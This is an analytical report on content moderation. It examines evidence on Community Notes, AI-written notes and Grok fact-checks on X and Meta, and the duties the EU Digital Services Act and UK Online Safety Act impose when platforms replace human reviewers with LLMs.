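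Roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared, since 11.6 ÷ 46.1 is about 0.25. The same calculation shows that about 60% of the views had also happened by then. An average post with a note reached 2.73 million views, compared with an estimated 2.89 million without one. Later viewers also saw the correction, a benefit that the view count doesn't measure.

Notes that appeared soon after the post had the largest effects. They also shortened chains of reposts, through which rumours often spread. In X's own randomised test, which Slaughter and colleagues cite, seeing a note made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost misinformation.

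An earlier study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), compared retweets and likes of misleading posts before and after X expanded the feature. It found no statistically significant change across the system as a whole, and it suggests that notes came too late to reduce engagement.

The two results are compatible. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, X showed notes on 16.9% of the posts, and those posts lost 11.6% of their reposts. If all the posts were equally popular, the reduction across the sample would be about 2%. A before-and-after comparison could easily miss an effect that small.

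### How many false posts get a note, and how soon

In September 2025 Meta said it had published about 6% of the 15,000 notes its contributors had written, according to the Buenos Aires Times. By the end of that month it had published over 2,000, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. X publishes a larger share but still rejects or never reaches a verdict on most notes. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of about 30,000 notes on health posts on X never got enough ratings for a verdict.

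For health posts, a median of 10.4 hours passed before anyone wrote a note, and raters then took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict. Across all of X, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes won approval a median of 6.2 hours after they were written. The average was 21.7 hours, because some took far longer. Notes written late took longer to win approval and won it less often.

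Volunteers often choose different posts from the ones professionals would check. Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, and on 20.5% of the posts it had checked on X. The debunked Instagram posts with no note included some about childhood vaccination, supposed benefits of nicotine pouches, and alleged fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

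These rates allow a rough estimate of how much sharing the notes prevent. If a note on Instagram reduced a post's lifetime reposts by 11.6%, as on X, notes on 3.0% of the posts would reduce the whole group's reposts by about 0.3%. On X, the reduction would be about 2.4%. The AFP study's estimate for Facebook's old programme was 8%.

The comparison is crude because it mixes platforms and measures single posts against whole stories. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that, for the claims professionals check, Meta's notes prevent much less sharing than professional fact-checking does. Notes may offset some of this difference by reducing the sharing of other posts, since volunteers can also correct politicians and opinion posts.

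The supply of raters limits how much writing more notes can help. On X, people and AI systems submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). The total number of ratings therefore grew by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 ≈ 1.03).

Volunteers also rely on professional fact-checkers. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that notes on already documented falsehoods were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. Another found that volunteers are faster than professionals but tend to build on professional checks when a false claim is common.

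The supply of fact-checks may shrink. In a survey of fact-checking organisations after Meta announced its US decision, 30% expected to publish less, 29% expected to cut jobs and 8% thought they might close, according to *Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (2025).

### Labels and cancelled shares in the EU

Meta's labelling in Europe gives some idea of what the United States lost. In the second half of 2025, Meta labelled over 17 million items on Facebook and 280,000 on Instagram there, according to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report. The Facebook labels drew on about 120,000 fact-check articles, an average of roughly 140 labelled items per article.

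Meta told Mantzarlis that it now puts notes on twice as many US posts a day as it used to label under fact-checking. Meta probably left out copies of posts that were automatically given fact-check labels, since there are so few notes compared with the number of labels in the EU.

Meta also reports how often people start to share a labelled post and then stop. The table shows the results for seven countries.

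| Attempted shares of labelled posts that users did not complete | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 62.4% | 65.5% |
| Spain | 60.3% | 67.4% |
| France | 57.8% | 67.1% |
| Italy | 55.2% | 63.9% |
| Germany | 49.5% | 60.9% |
| Poland | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| Romania | 28.7% | 59.4% |

These cancellations can't all be credited to the labels. People also abandon some shares of ordinary posts, and the report does not compare that rate with these. The warning also adds a step, and Henry and colleagues found that extra clicks alone reduce sharing. Meta could separate the effects by showing some users a warning with no fact-check in it. Even so, rates around 50% are in line with the 45% reduction in the French experiment.

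The number of labels seems to have fallen during 2025. Meta's filings report 49.34 million for the whole year, so the second half had a little over half as many as the first, if Meta counted the same way throughout. There may have been less misinformation to label, or fact-checkers may have rated fewer of the widely copied posts.

Besides labelling posts, Meta reduced the reach of 7.2 million Facebook items as likely misinformation over the same six months. Users appealed about 120,000 of these decisions, and Meta reversed 11,823. *From moderation to chaos* (Cazzamatta, 2026) examined 2,053 debunking articles by Meta's partners in eight European and Latin American countries. About 30% of the false content had disappeared, though it was unclear whether Facebook or the people who posted it had taken it down. Most of the rest was still online, with or without a label.

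### AI-written notes

X's own staff run the Community Writer, the most productive AI note writer. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it proposed 41% of all notes on X and produced 52% of the notes that users saw. It used only 22% of the ratings, which helps when raters are scarce.

The software needs fewer ratings because it discards weak notes early. One model picks out posts that are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and each write up to three drafts, or decline if the post needs no correction. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. Once raters can see a note, the software checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings.

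The Community Writer has extended coverage. On 42% of the posts with a visible note, no person had proposed one. Volunteers might have written some of those notes if the AI had not done so first, so the AI extended coverage to at most 42% of these posts. People are still essential, because 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

AI has saved less time than one might expect. The Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts for which it and someone else both proposed a note. It usually waits for signs that users doubt a post, such as a request for a note or a question to Grok. Half of the posts in its largest feed were more than three hours old when they entered it, and raters still had to judge the notes. Another AI writer, built by researchers outside X, was slower than people, although its notes got better ratings than the human average.

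The Community Writer learns from raters' approval, which doesn't guarantee that a note is accurate. If raters tend to accept confident notes with impressive links, training could make its notes more persuasive without making them more accurate. An outside check of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate, but it was published in 2024, before X let AI write notes. Repeating that check on a random sample of AI notes would be more informative than comparing approval rates again.

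Other evidence suggests that AI verdicts need checking. In *Request a Note* (2025), a GPT model judged 1,065 statements that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, had rated. The model agreed with PolitiFact on 80% of them. However, it accepted as true about 203 of the 1,016 false or mostly false statements and 40 of the 49 true ones, so only about one in six of the statements it accepted was true.

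Ordinary posts would cause the opposite problem. Suppose 950 of 1,000 posts are true and 50 are false. With the same error rates, the model would dispute 40 of the false posts and about 175 of the true ones. Readers who trusted it would lose confidence in many accurate posts. The AI writers on X can search the web and skip doubtful cases, so they may make fewer such mistakes, and human raters can stop some of the rest.

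In February 2026, X introduced a version of AI-generated Community Notes that gives people more influence over the text. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok uses their feedback to revise it.

### What Grok adds

*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that X users had asked Grok about. Nobody had proposed a note on 84.4% of them, and only 968 (3.3%) displayed one. Grok gave 30,390 answers, about 31 for every post with a visible note.

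People also usually asked Grok before the note appeared, with only 55 of the 968 posts displaying their note first. *Asking Grok* (2026) found a similarly small overlap in a larger sample, where about 11% of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about also appeared in the notes data.

Grok confirms that some posts are right, which visible notes seldom do. It rated about half of the posts true when they were weighted by likes. These confirmations could help readers who doubt accurate news, but a mistaken one may do more harm than no answer because it gives a false claim a second source.

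Counts of Grok's answers don't measure how many were correct. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to randomly sample the answers and have fact-checkers judge the same posts without seeing Grok's verdicts. They would also need to find out how many people read the answers.

### Meta before and after January 2025

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a before-and-after study of Meta. The researchers collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 US news organisations and compared reactions to them with reactions to posts by shops, sports leagues and other pages unrelated to news. Between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was showing users less news and politics, reactions to news fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose. Reactions to low-quality news sources fell the most.

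Meta reversed that policy in January 2025. Reactions to news then rose, especially to low-quality sources. The change in what Facebook recommended probably explains the rise. The end of Meta's US fact-checking programme cannot, because the data end on 13 February 2025 and the programme ran until that spring.

The study is also an imperfect measure of misinformation, because it counts reactions rather than views and low-quality outlets publish true stories as well as false ones. It is mainly useful here as a warning that the new recommendations could account for some of any increase in false news on Facebook between 2024 and late 2025.

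Several other changes would complicate the comparison. Meta loosened its rules on speech and phased out the automated systems that tracked hoaxes, according to Futurism. It had also refused to pay for posts that fact-checkers labelled false, but Nieman Lab pointed out that this rule would have no effect without fact-checkers to apply the label. People who invent hoaxes for money would then have more reason to post them. This last change, however, results from ending fact-checking, and it could increase the supply of false posts even if notes corrected each one as well as labels did.

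Meta says it still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes. The end of fact-checking mainly affects falsehoods that are unlikely to do either.

Indicator reported in January 2026 that viral hoaxes had made a comeback since Meta's decision. That is plausible, given the payments and the recommendations. But the article's author helped to set up the fact-checking programme, and examples of hoaxes cannot show how the total changed. A June 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate compares Facebook before and after the decision, but it measures threats to US lawmakers rather than false claims, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

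### A test that would isolate the effect

Researchers would need a random sample of what users saw, from before and after the change, in the United States and in countries that kept fact-checking. Trained people would label the sample for false claims, using one definition throughout and without knowing the date or country of each post. The estimate would then be:

effect = (change in the United States) − (change in the comparison countries)

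Suppose false posts rose from 1.0% to 1.6% of views in the United States and from 1.0% to 1.3% elsewhere. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves 0.3 percentage points that common causes, such as better AI image generators, do not explain. That difference could still reflect anything else that changed only in the United States, such as its politics.

Latin America offers a better opportunity. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* lists 16 countries in the test, from Mexico to Argentina. Meta made its other big policy changes well before the test. Only people in the test can see the notes so far, so there is still time to measure how much misinformation people see before the notes become public. If Meta then ended fact-checking first in some of the countries, chosen at random, the others would serve as a comparison. The countries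 share a language, so false posts and corrections would cross borders and make the effect look smaller than it is. Sixteen countries is also a small sample for random assignment.

To tell whether misinformation spread further, researchers would have to know which posts carried a label or a note, which ones Meta demoted, and when. Only Meta can supply some of this data, and its research library leaves much of it out. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what Meta sends to a user's browser for one Instagram post with what it gives researchers. The browser received 236 pieces of information and researchers received 100. Many of the pieces missing from the researchers' version were Meta's internal labels and flags.

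Meta told the Oversight Board that it plans to publish data on its notes in as much detail as X does, including the text, ratings and history of each note. Outsiders could then measure how many notes appear and how quickly. To find out whether people see more misinformation, they would also need a sample of the posts people view, including false posts that nobody wrote a note on.

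## What does the EU Digital Services Act require?

The DSA sets no minimum number of moderators, and a platform may let software remove a post without human review. But the platform must give the user reasons, and it may not leave complaints entirely to software. The largest platforms must also publish error rates for their automated tools, report how many moderators they have for each language, and assess the risks of their moderation systems every year. It is unsettled whether a platform must assess those risks before it replaces reviewers with an LLM. The closest precedent is the €550 million fine on the online marketplace AliExpress in July 2026, partly for overestimating its software and not checking properly whether it had enough reviewers.

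The strictest duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission supervises. National authorities supervise the rest. In August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so Reddit will have to report on its moderators as Meta and TikTok do. Reddit's volunteer moderators may not be counted, because the duty covers people whom the company itself dedicates to moderation.

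### Reasons and complaints

Suppose an LLM removes the video of racist graffiti because it misclassifies a quoted slur as an attack. Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the platform must send the woman who posted it a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must name the rule she supposedly broke, give the facts behind the decision, explain how to challenge it, and disclose whether the platform used software to find the video or in deciding to remove it. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, cuts off its advertising income or suspends an account, but not when it removes bulk commercial spam.

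An LLM's explanation can have little to do with the actual reason for its decision, so the woman could receive a well-written explanation of the hate-speech policy and still not learn that the model had misread her video.

Platforms also send these statements to the EU's public database. It seems likely that X has been labelling automated decisions there as manual. If so, it has given false information about its use of automation, which Article 17 requires it to disclose.

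A user has at least six months to complain to the platform about a moderation decision, free of charge. Article 20 contains the Act's clearest requirement for human involvement. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

That wording allows very different amounts of human work. A reviewer might watch the video and think the case through, or glance at an LLM's recommendation and approve it. Facebook users in the EU appealed about 2.25 million removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025. Spending two minutes on each appeal would take 75,000 hours, or about 83 people working 900 hours each over the six months. At ten seconds each, seven people could handle them all. Only the slower review is likely to catch an LLM's mistake, but a platform could argue that both meet Article 20.

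### Outside dispute settlement

Under Article 21, the woman can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. She pays nothing or a small fee, and the body normally has 90 days to decide. If she wins, the platform pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. The platform must take part in good faith, but the body cannot force it to restore the video. She can still go to court.

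In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. An overturned decision does not always mean that a body found the platform had made a mistake, because Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, has also ruled for users by default when a platform did not hand over the content.

Few people get as far as outside settlement. The bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about the three platforms in those six months, while Meta rejected about 1.46 million appeals over ordinary Facebook posts alone. Even if every dispute had come from those appeals, there would have been only about one for every 800 rejections. Outside settlement can help a determined user and expose some repeated errors, but it handles far too few cases to make up for a poor complaint system.

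### Published error rates and staff numbers

Article 15 requires companies to report on their moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, they must describe the tools' purposes and safeguards and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language.

The Act doesn't define accuracy, so Meta and TikTok have published figures that are hard to compare. It also doesn't require platforms to report an error rate for human reviewers, so even a flawless report on a platform's software would not show whether the software made fewer mistakes than the people it replaced.

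Article 42 also requires very large platforms to report the "human resources" they dedicate to moderation in each official language, along with the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. The duty is only to disclose, so a platform with no Dutch-speaking moderators can comply by reporting that it has none. However, the Commission can use that figure as evidence that the platform has not dealt with a risk in the Netherlands.

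### Risk assessments and audits

At least once a year, very large platforms must assess what the Act calls systemic risks. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public health and children. Article 34 lists a platform's "content moderation systems" among the factors to consider, along with its rules, how it enforces them, and differences between regions and languages. A fall in recall can increase the risk from illegal content, while a fall in precision can harm free expression, so an assessment should cover both.

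A platform that gives reviewers' work to an LLM changes its moderation system. Loosening the platform's rules changes what the system enforces, and moving the work to a cheaper contractor may change the reviewers' skills and workload. The yearly assessment should address each of these changes, but it can reach different conclusions about them.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. One listed measure is adapting the platform's "dedicated resources for content moderation". The Commission could therefore object to a staff cut that left a serious risk uncontrolled, even though the Act sets no required number of staff.

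Platforms have little official guidance on what would be enough to comply. National regulators and the Commission publish a yearly report on the main risks and how platforms respond to them. According to datalawgy's newsletter *DSA tracker #10*, the second edition described platforms' measures without singling out any as "best" or "good" practice.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks each very large platform every year, at the platform's expense. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must later publish the audit and the risk assessment, though it can leave out confidential material. Because the audit covers a past period, an auditor may not examine a staff cut until months after it happens.

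Article 74 allows the Commission to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, with revenue of $164 billion, the limit would be about $9.8 billion, almost 20 times what its 15,000 reviewers would cost in a year at the London wage. The fines on X, Temu and AliExpress were far smaller, between €120 million and €550 million. A company that expected a fine of that size might still save money by cutting staff, since it would save the wages every year.

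### Must a platform assess the risk before replacing reviewers?

If a very large platform replaced all human review of German hate-speech cases with an LLM, its next yearly risk assessment would have to cover the change, but that could come months after the switch. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act also requires an assessment "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks it covers. Whether the platform must assess the change beforehand therefore depends on whether the LLM reviewer counts as a functionality and whether its likely impact counts as critical.

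The platform could argue that a functionality is something users can use, such as live video, and that the switch would not introduce one because users would see the same reporting button and removal notices. The wording of the Act gives this argument some support. The general duty in Article 34 covers the service's "related systems, including algorithmic systems", while the duty to assess in advance mentions only functionalities. The drafters could have mentioned systems there too if they had wanted an assessment before every change to a system that users don't see.

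On the other hand, an LLM that decides which posts stay up performs a function of the service, whether or not users see it. The Act names moderation systems as a source of risk, and an advance assessment would achieve little if a company could skip it for the system that controls illegal content. A narrow reading would also be odd, because a company might have to assess a new reporting button but would not have to assess a new system that decides every report.

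A platform may still need to do a risk assessment even if its tests show fewer mistakes and suggest that the switch to AI would reduce risk. The Act refers to a critical impact on the risks and does not limit this to harmful impacts. Sound test results would be a large part of the assessment but a poor reason to skip it, since a good average can hide a bad result in one language.

The size of the change matters too. People were involved in about 6 million of TikTok's EU removals in the first half of 2026. If an LLM took over all of them with an error rate two percentage points higher, it would make about 120,000 more wrongful removals in six months. TikTok could reasonably call that effect minor, since it is about 0.1% of the company's EU removals. But if most of the extra mistakes affected Arabic speakers or posts about one election, the effect on those users could be critical.

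A platform could also introduce the LLM gradually, one category or language at a time, and argue that no single step was critical. The Commission would have good reason to look at the whole plan, because otherwise companies could avoid the duty by dividing a large change into small ones.

The Commission has already enforced the duty to assess the risks of new features before launch. In 2024 it opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back. In January 2026 the Commission began to investigate whether X had assessed the functions of its chatbot Grok before adding them to the platform. Users could see and use both products, so neither case settles whether the duty applies to an LLM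 that users don't see.

The AliExpress decision is closer on the facts. The company had overestimated how well its detection system worked and underestimated its moderators' workload, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026). The Commission found that AliExpress "did not properly evaluate whether it had sufficient staff", as quoted by datalawgy. A company can therefore break the law by failing to check its staffing, however many people it employs. DW reported the finding more broadly, saying the Commission had found too few staff. AliExpress said the decision ignored its "sound risk management framework" and the improvements it had made.

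That case concerned illegal products, and the published findings are based on the general duty to assess risks diligently, not the duty to assess them in advance. But the reasoning would also apply to a social platform that dismissed reviewers because it overestimated its AI.

The better reading is that a platform must assess the risk before an LLM takes over most human review in an important area, such as hate speech in a whole language. The duty to assess in advance probably doesn't apply when a platform replaces one model with a slightly better one, or tries an LLM on a small share of cases. A staff cut with no new system is harder to fit under that duty, because the platform deploys nothing, but the general duties in Articles 34 and 35 would still apply. No court has ruled on any of these questions.

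Platforms must keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request. If TikTok assessed its job cuts under the Act, the Commission can demand the tests and reasoning that the company did not share with British MPs.

### Enforcement since October 2025

The Commission usually asks for information, opens an investigation and issues preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. The Commission may then adopt a final decision, with or without a fine. A company can avoid that decision by offering changes that the Commission makes binding. The table lists the main steps against social platforms and marketplaces.

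| Date | Company | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Reporting illegal content and challenging decisions |
| October 2025 | Meta and TikTok | Preliminary findings | Researchers' access to data |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Blue checkmarks, advert archive, researchers' access to data |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Addictive design |
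| April 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Keeping out children under 13 |
| By early June 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Poor assessment and control of that risk |
| Summer 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | Public accounts for minors |
| Summer 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Addictive design |
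| November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding | "Rabbit hole" effects of its feed |
| November 2026 | Meta | Binding commitments | Reporting illegal content and challenging decisions |
| December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding | Scam adverts |

The fine on X was the first under the Act. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and exposed them to impersonation scams. X also made its advert archive hard to search and blocked researchers from public data. The fine did not concern X's staff cuts, its moderation decisions or the way it labels those decisions in the EU database. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, reports that the investigation began on 18 December 2023, so the Commission took almost two years to reach a decision on these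 three breaches.

X has appealed to the EU's General Court, alleging procedural flaws and bias, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*. The Commission has accepted X's plan to fix its advert archive and give eligible researchers free access to public data. The case was not about moderation, but better access could help outsiders study how X moderates content.

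The Temu decision is relevant mainly for its emphasis on evidence. When it announced the fine, the European Commission (2026) called failing to assess risks properly "a particularly serious infringement". The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) concludes that an assessment has to be specific to the platform. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu's plan to correct the breach, which the Commission accepted in October 2026, includes examining the limits of its own content moderation and using "reliable metrics". A social platform that relied on a few selected test results to justify replacing reviewers with AI would probably fall short of that standard.

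Most of the other preliminary findings concern how platforms recommend content or protect children. TikTok called the February finding on addictive design an "entirely meritless depiction" of its service, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. The November finding also concerned TikTok's recommendations, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

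### Meta's complaint system

In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too hard for people to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta's reporting process appeared to contain "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Users who appealed could not explain their reasons or attach evidence, such as a document proving that they owned a Facebook page. Meta denied that it had broken the law.

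On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promised changes binding and gave the company four months to make them, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. People who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

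The woman with the graffiti video could then explain that she was quoting the slur. The published commitments don't specify whether a person or an automated system will read her explanation. Martha Dimitratou runs Repro Uncensored, an organisation that tracks online censorship and collected more than 360 reports from EU countries in 2026. According to *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), she wants Meta to disclose who examines the evidence and how much of that work it automates. Account holders told her organisation that their attempts to get redress under the Act had mostly failed. People whose appeals succeed have less reason to contact such a group, so the reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

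The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean it had found Meta fully compliant. The Commission can open new proceedings, but in early December it had none pending on Meta's content moderation or complaint system.

Three days after accepting the commitments, the Commission issued preliminary findings on scam adverts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests several remedies, including "adequate training and resources to human reviewers". Meta says its AI does better than its review teams in some areas, including scams. The Commission did not blame the adverts on staff cuts, and it also wants better detection of fake accounts that post adverts in bulk, which software is well suited to do. Still, the Commission assumes in its proposal that Meta will keep people who can recognise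 a scam.

The Commission opened the complaint case in April 2024, and Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make the changes, long after LLMs took over much of the review work people did at the company.

### The disinformation code

The Act does not ban false statements that are otherwise legal, but it requires very large platforms to assess whether disinformation on their services threatens elections, public health or public debate, and to choose suitable measures. One option is to join the EU's disinformation code, which began as a voluntary agreement in 2018. Platforms, fact-checkers and other organisations strengthened it in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission recognised it as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July.

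Signing the code is still voluntary, and a company can choose which commitments to accept. The yearly audits of very large platforms now cover the commitments they have signed. The fact-checking commitments include working with independent fact-checkers across EU countries and languages, paying them fairly and using their work on the platform. X left the code in 2023. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos.

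Meta could end fact-checking in the EU without automatically breaking the Act. But its risk report lists fact-checking as one of its measures, so Meta would have to justify the change and show that the remaining ones were still effective. The Commission may also consider an unexplained refusal to join a code of conduct when deciding whether a platform has met its duties.

Community Notes would be easier than an LLM reviewer to bring under the duty to assess risks in advance, because people can see and use the feature. Meta would struggle to argue that replacing fact-checks with notes could not critically affect the spread of false claims. Since December 2023, the Commission has been examining whether X's notes are effective against manipulation in the EU, and that part of its investigation was still open when it fined X two years later.

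The Commission has also issued guidelines on risks to elections and is preparing a protocol for major incidents of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

### Over-removal and the charge of censorship

Critics of the Act argue that it encourages platforms to remove lawful posts. A platform is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it fails to act quickly after someone reports a post. Removing doubtful posts is the cautious choice, because leaving up an illegal post can lead to a lawsuit or a fine, while users seldom sue over the removal of a lawful one.

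A company that automates moderation can apply that caution by lowering the threshold at which the system removes posts. In the earlier example with a million posts, moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 1,000 more violations but wrongly removes 19,800 more permitted posts. A company that worried only about missed violations might accept that tradeoff.

The Act contains protections against wrongful removal. Platforms must consider free expression when they enforce their rules, and governments may not impose a general duty to monitor everything users post. The duties to give reasons and hear complaints exist largely to correct wrongful removals. Platforms have reversed about 50 million decisions after users appealed. Defenders can cite this total as proof that the protections work, while critics can use it to show how much goes wrong. The total doesn't show whether the Act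 caused any of the original removals, since platforms were already removing posts by mistake before the Act applied.

Meta sharply cut moderation on Instagram in the EU during 2025, when the Act was fully in force, which is evidence against the strongest form of the criticism. The Act may still push platforms to remove more of certain kinds of content, but it did not stop Meta from removing much less overall.

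Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in July 2025 that the Act forces American companies to censor Americans, because platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. After the EU fined X in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later that month, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to suppress opinions. One of them was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had promoted the Act.

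The Commission replied that the decision on X had nothing to do with censorship. It has the better argument in that case, since correcting the three breaches did not require X to remove any posts. EU and national laws define what is illegal, and the DSA sets procedures for dealing with it. The Commission also can't easily ban a platform. Peers describes the threshold as very high, since the platform would essentially have to refuse to remove illegal content and a court would be involved.

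The record also does not suggest that the Commission singles out American companies. According to Peers, nearly half of the companies on its list of very large services are not American. The fines on Temu and AliExpress, both founded in China, were larger than the one on X.

The American criticism is more persuasive about risk assessments. Harm to "civic discourse" is vague, and a platform might demote lawful political posts to satisfy a regulator that can fine it 6% of its turnover. Article 35 requires platforms to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights, but a company could still comply cautiously and never tell the public which opinions it had made harder to find. If it applied the change worldwide, Americans would see the effects. The Act doesn't require a worldwide change, and a platform could limit it to the EU, though running two systems would cost more.

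## What do UK and US law require?

UK law requires a platform to assess the risks of a significant change to its service before making it, and replacing much of its human review with AI would probably count as such a change. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has not publicly acted on TikTok's London job cuts, but on 30 October 2026 it defeated a court challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to its demands for detailed moderation data. US law leaves staffing and error rates largely to the companies, and protects them from most lawsuits over posts they miss or wrongly remove.

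### Assessing a change in advance

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals mainly with illegal content and material harmful to children. Platforms must assess the risks of illegal content, and of harm to children if children are likely to use the service. Sections 9 and 11 require them to carry out a further assessment before making a significant change to "any aspect of a service's design or operation".

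That wording is broader than the EU's. The DSA's duty to assess risks in advance mentions only "functionalities", so a company can argue that it doesn't cover an LLM that users never see. The same argument would fail in the UK, because moderation is clearly part of how a service operates. A platform could still argue that a change was not significant. That argument would be plausible if the platform replaced one model with a slightly better one, but not if an LLM took over all review of suspected terrorist posts.

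Moving the work to a cheaper contractor could also be a significant change, since the new reviewers may have less training or know less about the UK. The Act gives platforms more freedom to loosen their rules. A platform can stop banning lawful insults between adults, although it must consider whether the change would expose children to more abuse. It can also leave up most lawful misinformation. The Act doesn't require Meta to keep its UK fact-checking programme, though the company's UK policy director, Rebecca Stimson, told MPs in March 2026 that it was still running, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript.

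Platforms must complete risk assessments but need to submit them to Ofcom only if it formally asks, according to *Meta's children risk assessments*, Ofcom's reply to a freedom of information request. In March 2026, Ofcom told the platforms most used by children to notify it that they had assessed significant updates before deploying them (Ofcom, 2026). Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snap and YouTube agreed to notify it whenever they updated their assessments. TikTok promised to do so only "where required", according to Ofcom's *Update tech firms responses to our call for action to protect children*.

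Even with these promises, Ofcom might not learn of a staff cut. A company that doesn't consider the cut significant would not update its assessment, so it would have nothing to report.

Ofcom published a register of services with additional duties on 10 July 2026, a year later than planned, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026). The biggest social platforms and search engines on it must give Ofcom copies of their risk assessments. Ofcom reviewed more than 100 assessments from the first year and raised serious concerns with 11 platforms, all of which then revised or added to their submissions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications issued formal information requests to more than 30 providers*.

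### What Ofcom expects of moderation teams

Ofcom set out its expectations in its *Draft Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2024), which took effect in March 2025. A platform that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover. It may choose other measures instead, but must record how they meet those duties.

Under the codes, large services and those with several kinds of risk should set targets for how quickly and how accurately they moderate, and measure their performance. They should have enough resources to meet those targets and apply their policies, taking into account sudden surges in demand, such as during a riot, and the languages their UK users need. They should also train their moderators and fill gaps in the moderators' understanding of particular harms.

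The codes set no minimum number of moderators, and each platform chooses its own accuracy target. A company aiming for 85% accuracy may need far fewer reviewers than one aiming for 95%, yet both could have enough staff to meet their targets. The choice of measure also matters, because a system can be highly accurate overall and still miss many violations.

The codes are more specific about software that looks for known images of child sexual abuse. A platform should balance precision against recall when it sets up the software, and have people review an appropriate proportion of what it detects, based partly on how accurate the software is. A platform could therefore justify less human review, but only with strong test results.

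Ofcom is also concerned about wrongful removals. It has said that over-moderation stops children from accessing some harmless content, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*.

### Ofcom and TikTok's cuts

Ofcom has not announced an investigation or penalty over the London cuts. TikTok did not give MPs a risk assessment, but it may have carried one out, and Ofcom has the power to demand it.

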